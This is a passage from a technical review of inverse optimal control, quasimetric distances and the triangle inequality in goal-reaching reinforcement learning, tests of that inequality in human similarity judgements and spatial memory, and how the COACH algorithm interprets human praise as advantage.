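The correct solution is *p* = 1 and *q* = 1, but *p* = 2 and *q* = 3 also gives an error of zero, even though a driver with *q* = 3 would approach the goal 1.73 times as fast as one with *q* = 1. The calculation accepts this wrong solution because it ignores the minimum in the HJB equation. The observed control must also attain that minimum, which requires *p* = 1 and therefore *q* = 1.

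The algorithm in *Data-driven inverse optimal control for continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Asl, Le and Uchibe, 2026) similarly estimates some cost parameters from the expert's control policy and others from the HJB equation. In the cart example, the policy determines *p* and the equation then determines *q*.

The cart example has a unique answer only because the observer assumed a quadratic cost and fixed the price of effort at 1. Without such restrictions, any smooth function *V* fits. If $u_{\text{obs}}(x)$ is the control that the expert uses in state *x*, the cost rate

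$$\ell(x,u) = -\nabla V(x)^{\top} f(x,u) + \|u - u_{\text{obs}}(x)\|^2$$

satisfies the HJB equation, because the squared term is zero for the expert's control and positive for every other. Setting *V* to zero everywhere leaves only the squared term, which describes an expert whose sole aim is to move in exactly the observed way. This explanation fits all the data but gives no information about what the expert would do in a new task.

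*Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (2014) also finds several sources of ambiguity. It relaxes the optimality conditions, adds a constraint and penalises some solutions, and its simulations suggest that these additions are essential for an accurate estimate. In *Inverse Optimal Control from Demonstrations with Mixed Qualities*, Lee and his co-authors instead add bad demonstrations and look for a value function that satisfies the optimality condition on good demonstrations and violates it on bad ones. In three test environments, this worked better than using only good demonstrations, but the method requires someone to know which demonstrations are bad.

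### What the triangle inequality adds

A triangle inequality requires a cost-to-go with two endpoints. Let *D*(*x*, *z*) be the least cost of getting from state *x* to state *z*, and let *y* be any third state. As in the first section, joining the cheapest route to *y* and the cheapest route from there to *z* gives one of the available plans, so

$$D(x,z) \le D(x,y) + D(y,z)$$

The Bellman equation implies a one-step version of the triangle inequality. If an action in state *x* costs *c* and leads to state *x*′, then *D*(*x*, *z*) is at most *c* + *D*(*x*′, *z*), because the equation takes the minimum over all actions. Applying this bound at each step of the cheapest route from *x* to *y* gives the full inequality. A function that satisfies the Bellman equation exactly in every state, for every goal, therefore satisfies the triangle inequality.

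The full inequality is useful because an estimated value function satisfies the Bellman equation only approximately, and only where the algorithm has checked it. If each one-step comparison can be wrong by 0.1, the errors over a chain of 50 steps can add up to 5. The triangle inequality compares the beginning, middle and end of a path directly, and it also applies to pairs of states that no demonstration connects.

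Suppose all the recorded trips of the first cart, which has a cost of 2 per metre, begin within 6 metres of the goal. At larger distances, only the HJB equation constrains the estimate. It requires *V* to have a slope of 2 or −2, since both make the minimum zero. One wrong estimate rises to 12 at 6 metres, falls to 4 at 10 metres and rises to 24 at 20 metres. It satisfies the equation everywhere except at the two corners, which an algorithm that checks scattered points will probably miss. But if the same function gives the cost between any two points on the track, it violates the triangle inequality. A 20-metre trip would cost 24, but two 10-metre trips would cost only 8 in total.

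Some wrong estimates pass both tests. In one, the estimated cost rises to 12 at 6 metres and then zigzags between 6 and 12 forever. Any two trips of at least 3 metres have a combined cost of at least 12, the maximum for a single trip, and shorter trips cause no violations either. The inequality limits how high a trip's cost can be relative to the costs of its parts, so it does not rule out an estimate that is too low for all long trips.

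The inequality also leaves much of the ambiguity about costs untouched. Doubling every cost doubles both sides. Suppose instead that we give each state a number φ and add to the cost of every step the change in φ from its beginning to its end. The new cost of a trip is

$$D'(x,z) = D(x,z) + \varphi(z) - \varphi(x)$$

When we add the costs of the two legs, φ(*y*) cancels, so the new costs satisfy the inequality exactly when the old ones do. The inequality can therefore improve an estimate of the value function without identifying the true cost among them. This fits Mitsuhashi and Ishii's claim that the inequality helps to estimate a better representation of the value function.

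Mitsuhashi and Ishii tested their method on several inverse optimal control problems and on imitating time-dependent behaviour. According to their abstract, the method performed substantially better than an existing one. They also used it to imitate an expert's control of a two-link robot arm. Good imitation is evidence that the method learned a useful value function, but many costs can lead to the same behaviour (see the previous section).

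### Conditions for the inequality

The derivation joins two plans together and adds their costs. Each condition below is necessary for this to work in general.

| Condition | How the inequality can fail without it |
|---|---|
| Costs add up | If the cost is the square of the travel time, legs of 2 and 3 hours cost 4 and 9, but the whole trip costs 25. |
| The waypoint is a complete state | If "at the junction" ignores speed, the fastest way to reach the junction may leave a car going too fast to turn. |
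| The clock is part of the state, or time does not matter | Two legs of 6 seconds each meet a 10-second deadline separately but not together. |
| The cost of a step does not depend on the final goal | The first leg can be cheap for someone going to the waypoint and expensive for someone going further. |

Costs can differ by direction. If they are never negative, *D* is a quasimetric as defined in the first section.

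These conditions concern the minimum cost of a trip, so the inequality's success in control problems is not evidence about how people judge distance.

### Networks that always satisfy the inequality

Research on goal-reaching robots has made more use of the triangle inequality than inverse optimal control has. In the robotics research, the designer knows the cost of each step and wants to find the lowest-cost routes. Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, study the case where every action costs 1, so the distance from one state to another is the smallest number of actions needed to get there.

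They prove that three constraints determine this distance:

- The distance from a state to itself is zero.
- The distance is at most 1 if a single action can lead from the first state to the second.
- The triangle inequality holds for every set of three states.

Many functions satisfy all three, including one that is zero everywhere, but the true distance is the largest of them for every pair of states. Maximising the sum of all distances therefore recovers it. Wang and colleagues' quasimetric reinforcement learning relies on the same principle. Inverse optimal control cannot apply it directly when the cost of each step is also unknown, because an algorithm could make the distances arbitrarily large by raising the costs.

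Checking every set of three states is impractical. With 1,000 states there are a billion inequalities. A quasimetric network avoids this by assigning each state a list of numbers and calculating distances with a formula that can never violate the inequality. Steccanella and colleagues propose the following formula for lists of length *k*:

$$d(x,y) = \alpha \max_i\,(x_i - y_i)_+ + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (x_i - y_i)_+$$

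The subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the distance from (3, 1) to (1, 2) is 1.5 and the distance back is 0.75. The inequality holds because the drop in any coordinate between *x* and *z* is at most the drop between *x* and *y* plus the drop between *y* and *z*.

Training then adjusts the numbers assigned to each state. If a recorded journey takes seven steps from one state to another, the shortest route takes at most seven actions, even if the journey was aimless. MadDist, the better of the paper's two methods, uses these upper limits for pairs of states further apart than consecutive ones, while quasimetric reinforcement learning relies mainly on consecutive states.

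The researchers tested the learned distances in simulated mazes, where the learner steers a ball (PointMaze) or a four-legged robot (AntMaze). A simple planner tried random sequences of actions and used the learned distance to judge which came closest to the goal. The table gives the percentage of goals reached, averaged over five runs. PlanDist is an earlier method with a symmetric distance, and PlanDist-Simple replaces that distance with the new formula while keeping the old training objective.

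| Maze and training data | PlanDist | PlanDist-Simple | Quasimetric RL | MadDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium, random movement | 19 | 5 | 49 | 80 |
| PointMaze giant, long journeys | 69 | 77 | 87 | 93 |
| PointMaze giant, short fragments | 58 | 22 | 95 | 99 |
| PointMaze large, long journeys | 76 | 99 | 97 | 100 |

The training objective appears to matter as much as the formula. Replacing the symmetric distance with a quasimetric helped when the data contained long journeys, but made the results worse when the learner had to combine short fragments. Some differences are small compared with the variation in the results. In AntMaze, the standard deviation is more than 20 percentage points for both MadDist and quasimetric reinforcement learning. The planner had access to the true simulator, so the test measures the quality of the distances, not how well a robot would perform without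 a perfect model of its surroundings.

All four methods, including the symmetric one, use distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, so the table compares ways of satisfying it and doesn't show how much the inequality contributes.

### Rewards that depend on the goal

In many goal-reaching tasks, the learner receives −1 at each step until it reaches the goal. These rewards are easy to specify but hard to learn from, because they do not indicate whether the learner is getting closer. Dense rewards add a bonus for apparent progress. The bonus makes the reward for a step depend on the goal, which can break the last condition in the table.

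*Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* considers a standard kind of bonus for each step, equal to the fall in an estimate of the remaining cost, adjusted for discounting. The paper proves that the optimal values still satisfy the triangle inequality if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost.

This condition is not sufficient. For example, suppose three rooms are in a row, each step costs 1, and γ is 0.9. Going from the first room to the second or from the second to the third costs 1, and going from the first to the third costs 1.9. An estimate of 1 for all three trips is never too high. The bonuses reduce the cost of each trip by its estimate, leaving 0, 0 and 0.9, so the long trip now costs more than its two parts together. The proof is wrong here because it uses the bonuses for approaching the waypoint on the first leg of the combined trip, but someone heading for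 the final goal receives different bonuses.

A bonus based on a goal-independent φ avoids this problem when there is no discounting, as calculated earlier. A goal-dependent estimate also avoids it if the detour through a waypoint never adds more to the estimated cost than to the true cost. The example violates this condition because the detour adds 1 to the estimated cost but only 0.1 to the true discounted cost.

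The paper's experiments cover 12 simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand. Dense rewards significantly improved learning in four tasks and did not significantly worsen it in any. These results support using such rewards, but they measure how often the robot succeeded, not whether its values obeyed the inequality.

The same paper gives a condition under which the values of suboptimal policies satisfy the inequality. For every starting point and goal, a policy's loss compared with the best policy must lie between some fixed positive amount and twice that amount. The losses on two short trips then add up to at least the loss on the long one, so the inequality carries over from the best policy to the suboptimal one. This strong assumption excludes the optimal policy, whose loss is zero, and anyone who is efficient on short trips but takes a bad route on long ones.

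### Random outcomes

If actions have random outcomes, there are several ways to define the distance to a goal. Steccanella and colleagues define it as the fewest actions that could reach the goal. This distance still satisfies the triangle inequality, but it can be misleading. If each push has a 1 in 100 chance of opening a door, the distance through the door is one action, although getting through takes 100 pushes on average.

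The average number of steps has a different problem. Suppose the only route to a goal has a 10% chance of ending in a ditch with no way out. The average time to the goal is then infinite, however short the route is. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, propose a distance that remains finite in such cases. They let $p^{\pi}(g \mid s)$ be the discounted share of future time that a policy π spends in state *g* after starting in state *s*, and define

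$$d(s,g) = \min_{\pi} \log \frac{p^{\pi}(g \mid g)}{p^{\pi}(g \mid s)}$$

If the traveller can stay at the goal, the numerator is 1. A route of *k* steps that always succeeds gives a denominator of γ to the power *k*, so the distance is proportional to the number of steps. A 10% chance of ending in the ditch multiplies the denominator by 0.9. With γ = 0.9, this risk adds as much distance as one extra step.

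Myers and colleagues prove that this distance is a quasimetric even when outcomes are random. Discounts and probabilities of success multiply along a route, and the logarithm turns the products into sums. Without dividing by the share of time that a traveller who starts at the goal spends there, the distance from a state to itself could be greater than zero, because the traveller may be unable to stay.

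Their experiments also test the triangle inequality more directly. Contrastive reinforcement learning learns which states tend to follow one another but does not enforce the inequality. One of the new methods fits a quasimetric network to the same learned features. The table shows the percentage of goals reached in AntMaze, with two sets of training data for each maze.

| Maze | Without the inequality | With the inequality |
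|---|---|---|
| Small | 79.8 and 77.6 | 97.0 and 90.5 |
| Medium | 72.6 and 71.5 | 72.3 and 71.8 |
| Large | 48.6 and 54.1 | 59.2 and 63.6 |

Adding the inequality improved results by about 10 points in the large maze but made no difference in the medium one. A second version, which trains the quasimetric network directly, reached 68.0% and 74.5% in the large maze, compared with 52.9% and 51.5% for quasimetric reinforcement learning. These comparisons used small neural networks.

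*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the triangle inequality to longer tasks. It starts from a trade-off between existing methods. Those that learn from one step at a time can in theory find the best route, but their errors build up over long tasks. Learning from whole recorded trajectories avoids this problem, but it estimates how long the recorded behaviour took rather than how long the best behaviour would take.

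Their method picks a random waypoint on a recorded journey and estimates the distance to the goal as the recorded time to the waypoint plus the estimated distance from there. A quasimetric network then lowers any distance for which the data imply a shorter route. In the accompanying theory, this correction replaces each distance with the cheapest combination of two legs:

$$d_{\text{new}}(x,z) = \min_{y}\,\big[d(x,y) + d(y,z)\big]$$

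Zheng and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps and that it let a real robot arm combine skills that appeared only separately in its training data. Their theorem guarantees that the resulting policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour for every starting point and goal, if the number of states is finite and the data cover every action in each state.

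## Distance and similarity judgements assumed to form a metric

The networks in the previous section learn distances from recorded journeys. In other methods, researchers show people several robot motions, poses or images, ask which are most alike or closest, and fit a distance to the answers. Shortest-path distances obey the triangle inequality because a traveller can join two paths, but no such argument applies to judgements of similarity.

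### Similarity questions about robot motions

A robot that learns a reward from raw sensor data must learn which features of a motion matter to a person and how much each one matters. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) separate these tasks. They first show a person three trajectories (recorded motions) and ask which two are most similar. Someone who cares about a robot arm's height above the table will pair two low trajectories even if they differ in other ways.

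A neural network φ then turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. The method measures the distance between two trajectories by

$$d(x,y) = \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(y)\|^2$$

If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, training tries to reduce the penalty

$$\max\big(d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \alpha,\,0\big) + \max\big(d(A,B) - d(B,C) + \alpha,\,0\big)$$

The penalty is zero when A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by a margin of at least α. Afterwards, the robot learns each person's reward from pairwise choices, using a Bradley-Terry model that takes φ's output as input. The similarity questions aren't about preferences, so people with different preferences can contribute to the same φ.

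In a simulation with a seven-joint arm, each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers and the simulated person cared about four features. With 1,000 similarity answers, the learned rewards predicted new choices better than rewards built on any rival representation, including those trained on 1,000 preference answers. With 100 similarity answers, the method without extra pre-training did no better than chance.

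Bobu and colleagues also asked ten people 100 similarity questions each, after telling them that the arm's distances from the table and from a laptop mattered. The resulting φ was twice as predictive of these two features as a random network. It also improved predictions of people's preferences, even for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants struggled to trade off the two features, and some judged similarity differently depending on their viewing angle.

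The squared distance in the formula does not obey the triangle inequality. For example, if φ places three trajectories at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, their squared distances are 1, 1 and 4. This does little harm, because the square root obeys the inequality and puts all pairs in the same order. But the square root is a metric whatever people answer, so the method's success does not show whether people's judgements obey the inequality.

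### Questions about the closest pose

Jeon and Dragan (2018), in *Configuration Space Metrics*, study distances between the poses of a robot arm. If *q* and *q′* list the joint angles of two poses, the distance between them is

$$d(q,q') = \sqrt{(q-q')^{\top} M (q-q')}$$

The matrix *M* sets the weight of each joint's movement and can also reduce the distance assigned to moving certain joints together. With weights of 1 for the shoulder and 4 for the elbow, turning the elbow by 10 degrees covers the same distance as turning the shoulder by 20. Ordinary Euclidean distance gives all joints the same weight. *M* must be symmetric and positive definite, so it always produces a metric.

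The researchers showed 23 people a three-joint arm and a point that its hand had to reach. In each of 36 questions, participants picked which of four final poses was closest to the starting pose, and separately which was the most similar-looking, the most natural and the most predictable. The researchers then fitted *M* so that closer poses would be chosen more often. They repeated the study with 20 people and a seven-joint arm. The table shows the Kullback-Leibler divergence between predicted and actual answers about closeness, where lower is better.

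| Arm and task | Euclidean distance | Fitted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Three joints, hand moves towards the base | 13.2 | 2.1 |
| Three joints, hand moves away from the base | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Seven joints, hand moves towards the base | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Seven joints, hand moves away from the base | 11.6 | 2.4 |

Jeon and Dragan chose *M* to fit these answers, so some improvement was to be expected, but in two of the four cases it was large. In both, the fitted distance gave elbow movements a large weight. Comparing two metrics shows that people don't weight all joints equally, but it doesn't show that their judgements obey the triangle inequality. They also fitted a separate *M* for each row, so a pose reached by moving in and then out would involve two different matrices, and distances that mix the two need not obey the inequality.

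### How the inequality saves questions

If a person's judgements form a metric, any two distances among three items limit the third. If A is 1 away from B and 5 away from C, then B and C must be between 4 and 6 apart. To find the item closest to B, we can rule out C without asking how far apart B and C are, because A is closer.

*Learning Nearest Neighbor Graphs from Noisy Distance Samples* (Mason, Tripathy and Nowak, 2019) presents ANNTri, an algorithm that finds the nearest neighbour of every item in a set. ANNTri keeps an upper and a lower bound on each distance, and narrows these bounds by repeating questions and by applying the triangle inequality to earlier answers. It stops asking about pairs once the bounds show that they cannot be nearest neighbours.

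How many questions the triangle inequality saves depends on how the items are arranged. Without the inequality, the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of items *n*. If the items form well-separated clusters, which in turn form larger clusters, the number of questions a simplified version of the algorithm needs grows only as *n* log *n*, apart from a factor for noise. But if every distance lies between some number *r* and 2*r*, the inequality saves no questions. Two distances in this range differ by at most *r* and add up to at least 2*r*, so the limits they place on a third distance exclude nothing in the range.

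### The shoe images

Mason and colleagues tested ANNTri on human judgements of 85 images of shoes. Participants on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk had answered questions of the form "is *j* or *k* more similar to *i*?", covering every possible combination. The researchers combined these answers to estimate how often people would pick a given pair as the most similar of three. For shoes *i* and *j*, this share is

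$$s(i,j) = \text{average over } k \text{ of } P(i \text{ is more like } j \text{ than } k)\times P(j \text{ is more like } i \text{ than } k)$$

The third shoe *k* is equally likely to be any of the other 83. The paper calls the share a distance, although it is higher for pairs that are more alike. The paper's printed formula is also inconsistent about the direction. Subtracting the share from 1 is a natural way to obtain a distance.

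Mason and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the distances violate the triangle inequality. They also report that a looser version holds for every set of three shoes:

$$d(i,j) \le 1.47\,\big[d(i,k) + d(j,k)\big]$$

They call a distance of this kind a "quasi-metric", although it is not a quasimetric in the sense used in earlier sections.

The low rate of violations is weaker evidence than it appears. In any set of three shoes, the shares for the three pairs add up to at most 1, so the average share is at most a third. If distance is 1 minus the share, the average distance is at least two thirds. Two distances of average size then add up to at least 1.33, and no distance can exceed 1, so most sets of three satisfy the inequality automatically. The distances also pool answers from many people, so they do not show whether any one person's judgements form a metric.

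ANNTri needed between a fifth and a tenth as many questions as random questioning to reach the same accuracy. Most of this saving came from choosing questions adaptively. At moderate accuracy, the same procedure without the triangle inequality needed only about twice as many questions as ANNTri, and the paper attributes the small difference to the judgements being noisy and subjective. Requiring the distances to be Euclidean did more harm. A standard method that places the shoes in a 16-dimensional space got 52% of the nearest neighbours wrong even with all the data.

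### Why rank order cannot refute the inequality

Asking which pair is most alike reveals the order of distances but not their sizes. Suppose someone's distances are 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 3 from A to C. These break the triangle inequality, since 3 is more than 1 + 1. Adding 1 to each distance gives 2, 2 and 4, which satisfy it. The order is the same, so any question about which pair is closer has the same answer.

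Adding a constant *k* to every distance in a finite set raises the direct distance by *k* and the sum of the two legs by 2*k*, so a large enough *k* removes every violation of the triangle inequality. The differences between distances stay the same, so we cannot use ratings to refute the inequality unless we know which rating corresponds to a distance of zero.

Adding 100 instead of 1 gives distances of 101, 101 and 103. The inequality now holds easily, but it can no longer reduce the number of questions because all the distances lie between *r* and 2*r*.

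Similarity questions can still reveal that no fixed distance fits a person's answers. Suppose someone pairs A with B when shown A, B and C, pairs A with C when shown A, C and D, and pairs A with D when shown A, B and D. These answers make AB shorter than AC, AC shorter than AD, and AD shorter than AB, which is impossible. The contradiction arises with or without the triangle inequality, because the answers give the pairs no consistent order.

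### Tversky's objections

In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) questions whether similarity is a distance. His best-known example, based on William James, is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. Tversky acknowledges that such examples do not necessarily refute the triangle inequality, but he presents them as a reason to doubt it.

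In Tversky's alternative theory, people compare features. Shared features make two things more alike and unshared ones make them less alike. Suppose that Jamaica has one feature (Caribbean), Russia has another (communist) and Cuba has both. If dissimilarity is the number of unshared features, it is 1 between Cuba and each of the other countries and 2 between Jamaica and Russia, which satisfies the triangle inequality. But if similarity is the number of shared features divided by the average number of features in the pair, Cuba scores 2/3 with each of the others, and Jamaica and Russia score 0. Subtracting these scores from 1 gives dissimilarities of 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which violate the inequality. Both rules are special cases of formulas in Tversky's paper, so a feature theory alone does not imply that the inequality fails.

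Tversky's experiments provide stronger evidence against symmetry. Two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale. One group judged how similar Poland was to the USSR, for example, and the other judged how similar the USSR was to Poland. Ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country came second. In another experiment, 32 people saw two letters in quick succession and indicated whether they were the same. They confused a letter with a standard that contained all its lines, as E contains F, 17.1% of the time, compared with 12.4% when the roles were reversed.

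A quasimetric can represent such differences in direction, which also arise in physical tasks. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) learn distances from 220,847 video clips of people handling objects, rather than from similarity judgements. One version predicts the time needed to get from one image to another, so its distances can differ by direction.

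Tversky also found that similarity depends on the other options available, which is a more serious problem for questions about sets of three. He asked two groups of 50 people which of three faces was most similar to a neutral face. Both groups had the same frowning face and the same smiling face as options, but the third face differed between the groups.

| Third option | Chose the frowning face | Chose the smiling face |
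|---|---|---|
| Another smiling face | 44% | 42% |
| Another frowning face | 12% | 80% |

Some change is expected because similar options split the same votes. But if each person's distances were fixed, nobody who preferred the frowning face to the smiling one would switch to the smiling one when the third option changed. The smiling face could gain only the 14% who had chosen the other smiling face, for a total of 56%. The observed 80% is well above this, even allowing for chance differences between the groups. The neutral face apparently became more similar to the smiling one when frowns were more common, which no metric or quasimetric with fixed distances can represent.

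A similar experiment with countries is less conclusive. When Norway replaced Poland as an option, the share of people who called Hungary most similar to Austria rose from 36% to 60%. Fixed distances would allow a rise to at most 51%, and with only 35 people per group, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

### Tversky and Gati's extra assumption

Testing the triangle inequality with rank-order data requires an assumption that rules out adding a constant to every distance. Tversky and Gati, in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality* (1982), use segmental additivity, the assumption that distances add up along a segment between two objects. If B lies on the segment from A to C, at distance 1 from each, then A and C are 2 apart. Adding 1 to every distance would give 2, 2 and 3, which no longer add up.

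Additivity and the triangle inequality can be tested together using drawings that vary in two attributes, each with levels 0, 1 and 2. The drawing (1, 1) lies on the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2), so by additivity the distance between those two endpoints is the sum of its two diagonal halves. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the length of the detour through the corner (2, 0). The two diagonal halves therefore cannot both be longer than the corresponding legs of the detour. Checking this takes only two judgements about which pair of drawings is more dissimilar.

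Tversky and Gati predicted that people would violate this condition. The two drawings in each leg of the detour share an attribute, and under Tversky and Gati's feature theory this makes them seem especially alike. They tested the prediction with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, whose attributes people can easily separate, and the results supported it.

These results show that the triangle inequality and segmental additivity cannot both be true of such judgements, but not which one is false. In a companion study with 244 students, *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, Gati and Tversky found reasons to doubt how geometric models turn attributes into distances. For example, adding a new attribute with the same value to two figures made them seem more similar, although the differences between them had not changed. One could therefore keep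 the triangle inequality and reject additivity, but would then need another way to determine the sizes of the distances.

### A test with similarity ratings

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, fix the sizes with a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, according to which similarity falls exponentially with distance. If similarity is exp(−*d*), adding distances corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes

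$$\text{Sim}(A,C) \ge \text{Sim}(A,B) \times \text{Sim}(B,C)$$

Similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 thus require the third to be at least 0.4.

The researchers recruited 431 people online, who rated pairs of countries or pairs of general items from 1 to 9. They rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and excluded people whose ratings varied too much or too little, which left 191 people for the countries and 197 for the general items. Random ratings would violate the triangle inequality 25% of the time, so the researchers counted a set of three as a violation only if significantly more than 25% of people violated it. They found violations in 4 of 19 sets of countries and 10 of 21 sets of general items.

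| Set (A, B, C) | People who broke the inequality |
|---|---|
| Razor, knife, fork | 59.4% |
| Feather, fur, bear | 54.3% |
| India, Pakistan, Iran | 49.7% |
| Jamaica, Cuba, Russia | 41.4% |
| Ireland, Madagascar, Mozambique | 16.8% |

Yearsley and colleagues chose all 40 sets because they expected violations, so the results do not show how common violations are in general. They mention an earlier study in which the rate was at most 0.13%, but it calculated similarities from feature lists instead of asking people for ratings.

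The choice of zero matters here too. Suppose someone rates the two similar pairs 3 and the remaining pair 1. The rescaled values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which break the inequality because 0.25 × 0.25 is more than 0. If the lowest rating instead meant a similarity of 0.2, the values would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which satisfy it because 0.4 × 0.4 is only 0.16. Violations from more extreme ratings are harder to remove this way. Ratings of 7, 7 and 1 would become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, which still break the inequality because 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64.

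Some psychologists have tried to preserve the distance model by assuming that people attend to different attributes for different pairs. Someone might compare Jamaica with Cuba by location and Cuba with Russia by politics. Each judgement then comes from a metric, but the judgements for all three pairs together need not obey the triangle inequality. Yearsley and colleagues object that these accounts do not predict which attributes people will attend to. Even if these accounts are correct, shifting attention causes errors in an algorithm that fits a single distance function to all the answers.

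### Distances in spatial memory

Physical distances form a metric, so memories of places might seem more likely to form one too. Warren and colleagues tested this in *Wormholes in virtual space* (2017) by having people walk through a virtual hedge maze. Two "wormholes" moved walkers to another part of the maze and rotated them without their noticing. After learning where several objects were, participants tried to walk straight from one object to another.

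Participants' shortcuts were strongly biased towards where the wormholes made the objects seem to be. Errors averaged 37 degrees in one experiment and 41 in the other, close to the 45 degrees expected if people relied entirely on the routes they had walked. Participants were unaware that the maze was impossible. Warren and colleagues conclude that people remember a network of places with approximate path lengths and turning angles, and that these measurements do not fit together on one map.

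This is evidence against people having an accurate Euclidean map, which is a stronger assumption than the triangle inequality. The shortest walking distances in the maze obey the inequality even when the routes use a wormhole. If people remembered these distances perfectly, they would form a metric that no flat map could reproduce.

People could still be using a flat map, if the map is distorted. In *Metric information in cognitive maps* (2023), Baumann and Mallot fitted a network of remembered paths as closely as possible into two-dimensional Euclidean space. The resulting map predicted people's shortcuts in a wormhole maze as well as the network did, even though it cannot represent the wormholes correctly.

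## Praise and criticism read as advantage: the COACH algorithm

Someone training a dog or a robot often responds to each action with little more than "good" or "bad". Before an algorithm can learn from this feedback, its designer has to decide what quantity the words stand for. The COACH algorithm treats them as the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the learner usually does. This implies that praise should disappear once the learner has mastered the task. In experiments, people do cut back their praise, but more slowly than this interpretation implies.

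### Three interpretations of "good"

The simplest approach treats praise as a reward and trains the learner to collect as much of it as possible. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that scored a trainer's positive signals as +0.5, negative signals as −0.5 and silence as zero. The learner found useful policies when the trainer was consistent and did worse when the feedback changed over time.

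TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats feedback as a fixed judgement of the action. It assumes that the trainer has already considered the action's consequences, so the learner doesn't have to plan ahead. The algorithm fits a function $\hat{H}$ to the trainer's feedback *H* by minimising

$$\sum_t \big[\hat{H}(s_t,a_t) - H(s_t,a_t)\big]^2$$

and then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in each state. Because TAMER looks only one step ahead, it makes little practical difference whether we call this quantity a reward or an optimal Q-value. Zhang and Torabi's 2021 survey puts TAMER under value, while their earlier one, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), puts it under reward.

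*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which is designed for trainers whose feedback depends on the learner's current policy. For example, a task might have a single decision between three actions, with Q-values of 10, 8 and 6. Early in training, the learner picks them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so its average value is 7.4. Later it always picks the best one.

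| Action | Q-value | Advantage early in training | Advantage once the learner always picks the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | +2.6 | 0 |
| Middling | 8 | +0.6 | −2 |
| Worst | 6 | −1.4 | −4 |

A trainer of the kind that TAMER assumes would give the same feedback at both times. If feedback is the advantage, it must instead satisfy two constraints in every state:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A^{\pi^{\star}}(s,a) \le 0$$

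The first constraint holds for any policy, because the value of a state is the average of its Q-values weighted by how often the learner takes each action. In the early column, 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.4 is zero. The second constraint restates Bellman optimality, the condition that no action can improve on an optimal policy. A perfect learner should therefore get no praise, only silence for correct actions and criticism for mistakes.

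The middling action earns praise early and criticism later, although its consequences don't change. The gaps between actions also stay the same in this task, so the feedback for all three should fall by 2.6. In longer tasks the gaps can change too, because an action's value depends on what the learner does afterwards.

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this pattern matches techniques that animal trainers use. Trainers reduce rewards as an animal learns, respond more strongly to bigger improvements, and reward a mediocre action until the animal can do better. Reducing rewards also saves work, because the trainer can stop responding once the behaviour is right.

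### How COACH learns without a critic

The learner's policy depends on a list of adjustable numbers θ. After the learner takes action *a* in state *s* and the trainer gives feedback *f*, COACH changes these numbers by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the step size. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and criticism moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often.

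The update comes from actor-critic algorithms, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the value function *V*. After each step the critic computes $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which measures how much better the step went than expected. If *V* is accurate, this quantity equals the advantage on average. A trainer who supplies the advantage directly replaces the critic, so the learner needs neither a value function nor a reward function.

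Suppose the learner in the three-action task keeps a score for each action and picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores. Each score then changes on average by α times the action's probability times its advantage. These average changes are 0.52α, 0.18α and −0.70α, so the learner shifts towards the two better actions.

Feedback of 10, 8 and 6 would produce the same average change. Adding a constant to the feedback for every action does not change the average update, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. Individual updates would be less reliable, since feedback of 6 for the worst action makes that action more likely until updates for the other actions correct the error. MacGlashan and colleagues' proof covers any feedback that equals the current Q-value minus a number that is the same for all actions in a state. Praise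 that never fades is therefore harmless on average in this basic version, as long as the differences in feedback between actions are correct.

Undeserved praise does more harm in the version for robots. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, so the algorithm assigns feedback to an action from a few steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a decaying record of recent actions, and gives each one some credit for the latest feedback. If every step brings a little undeserved praise, earlier actions gain credit for any steps that follow, which gives the learner an incentive to avoid finishing the task.

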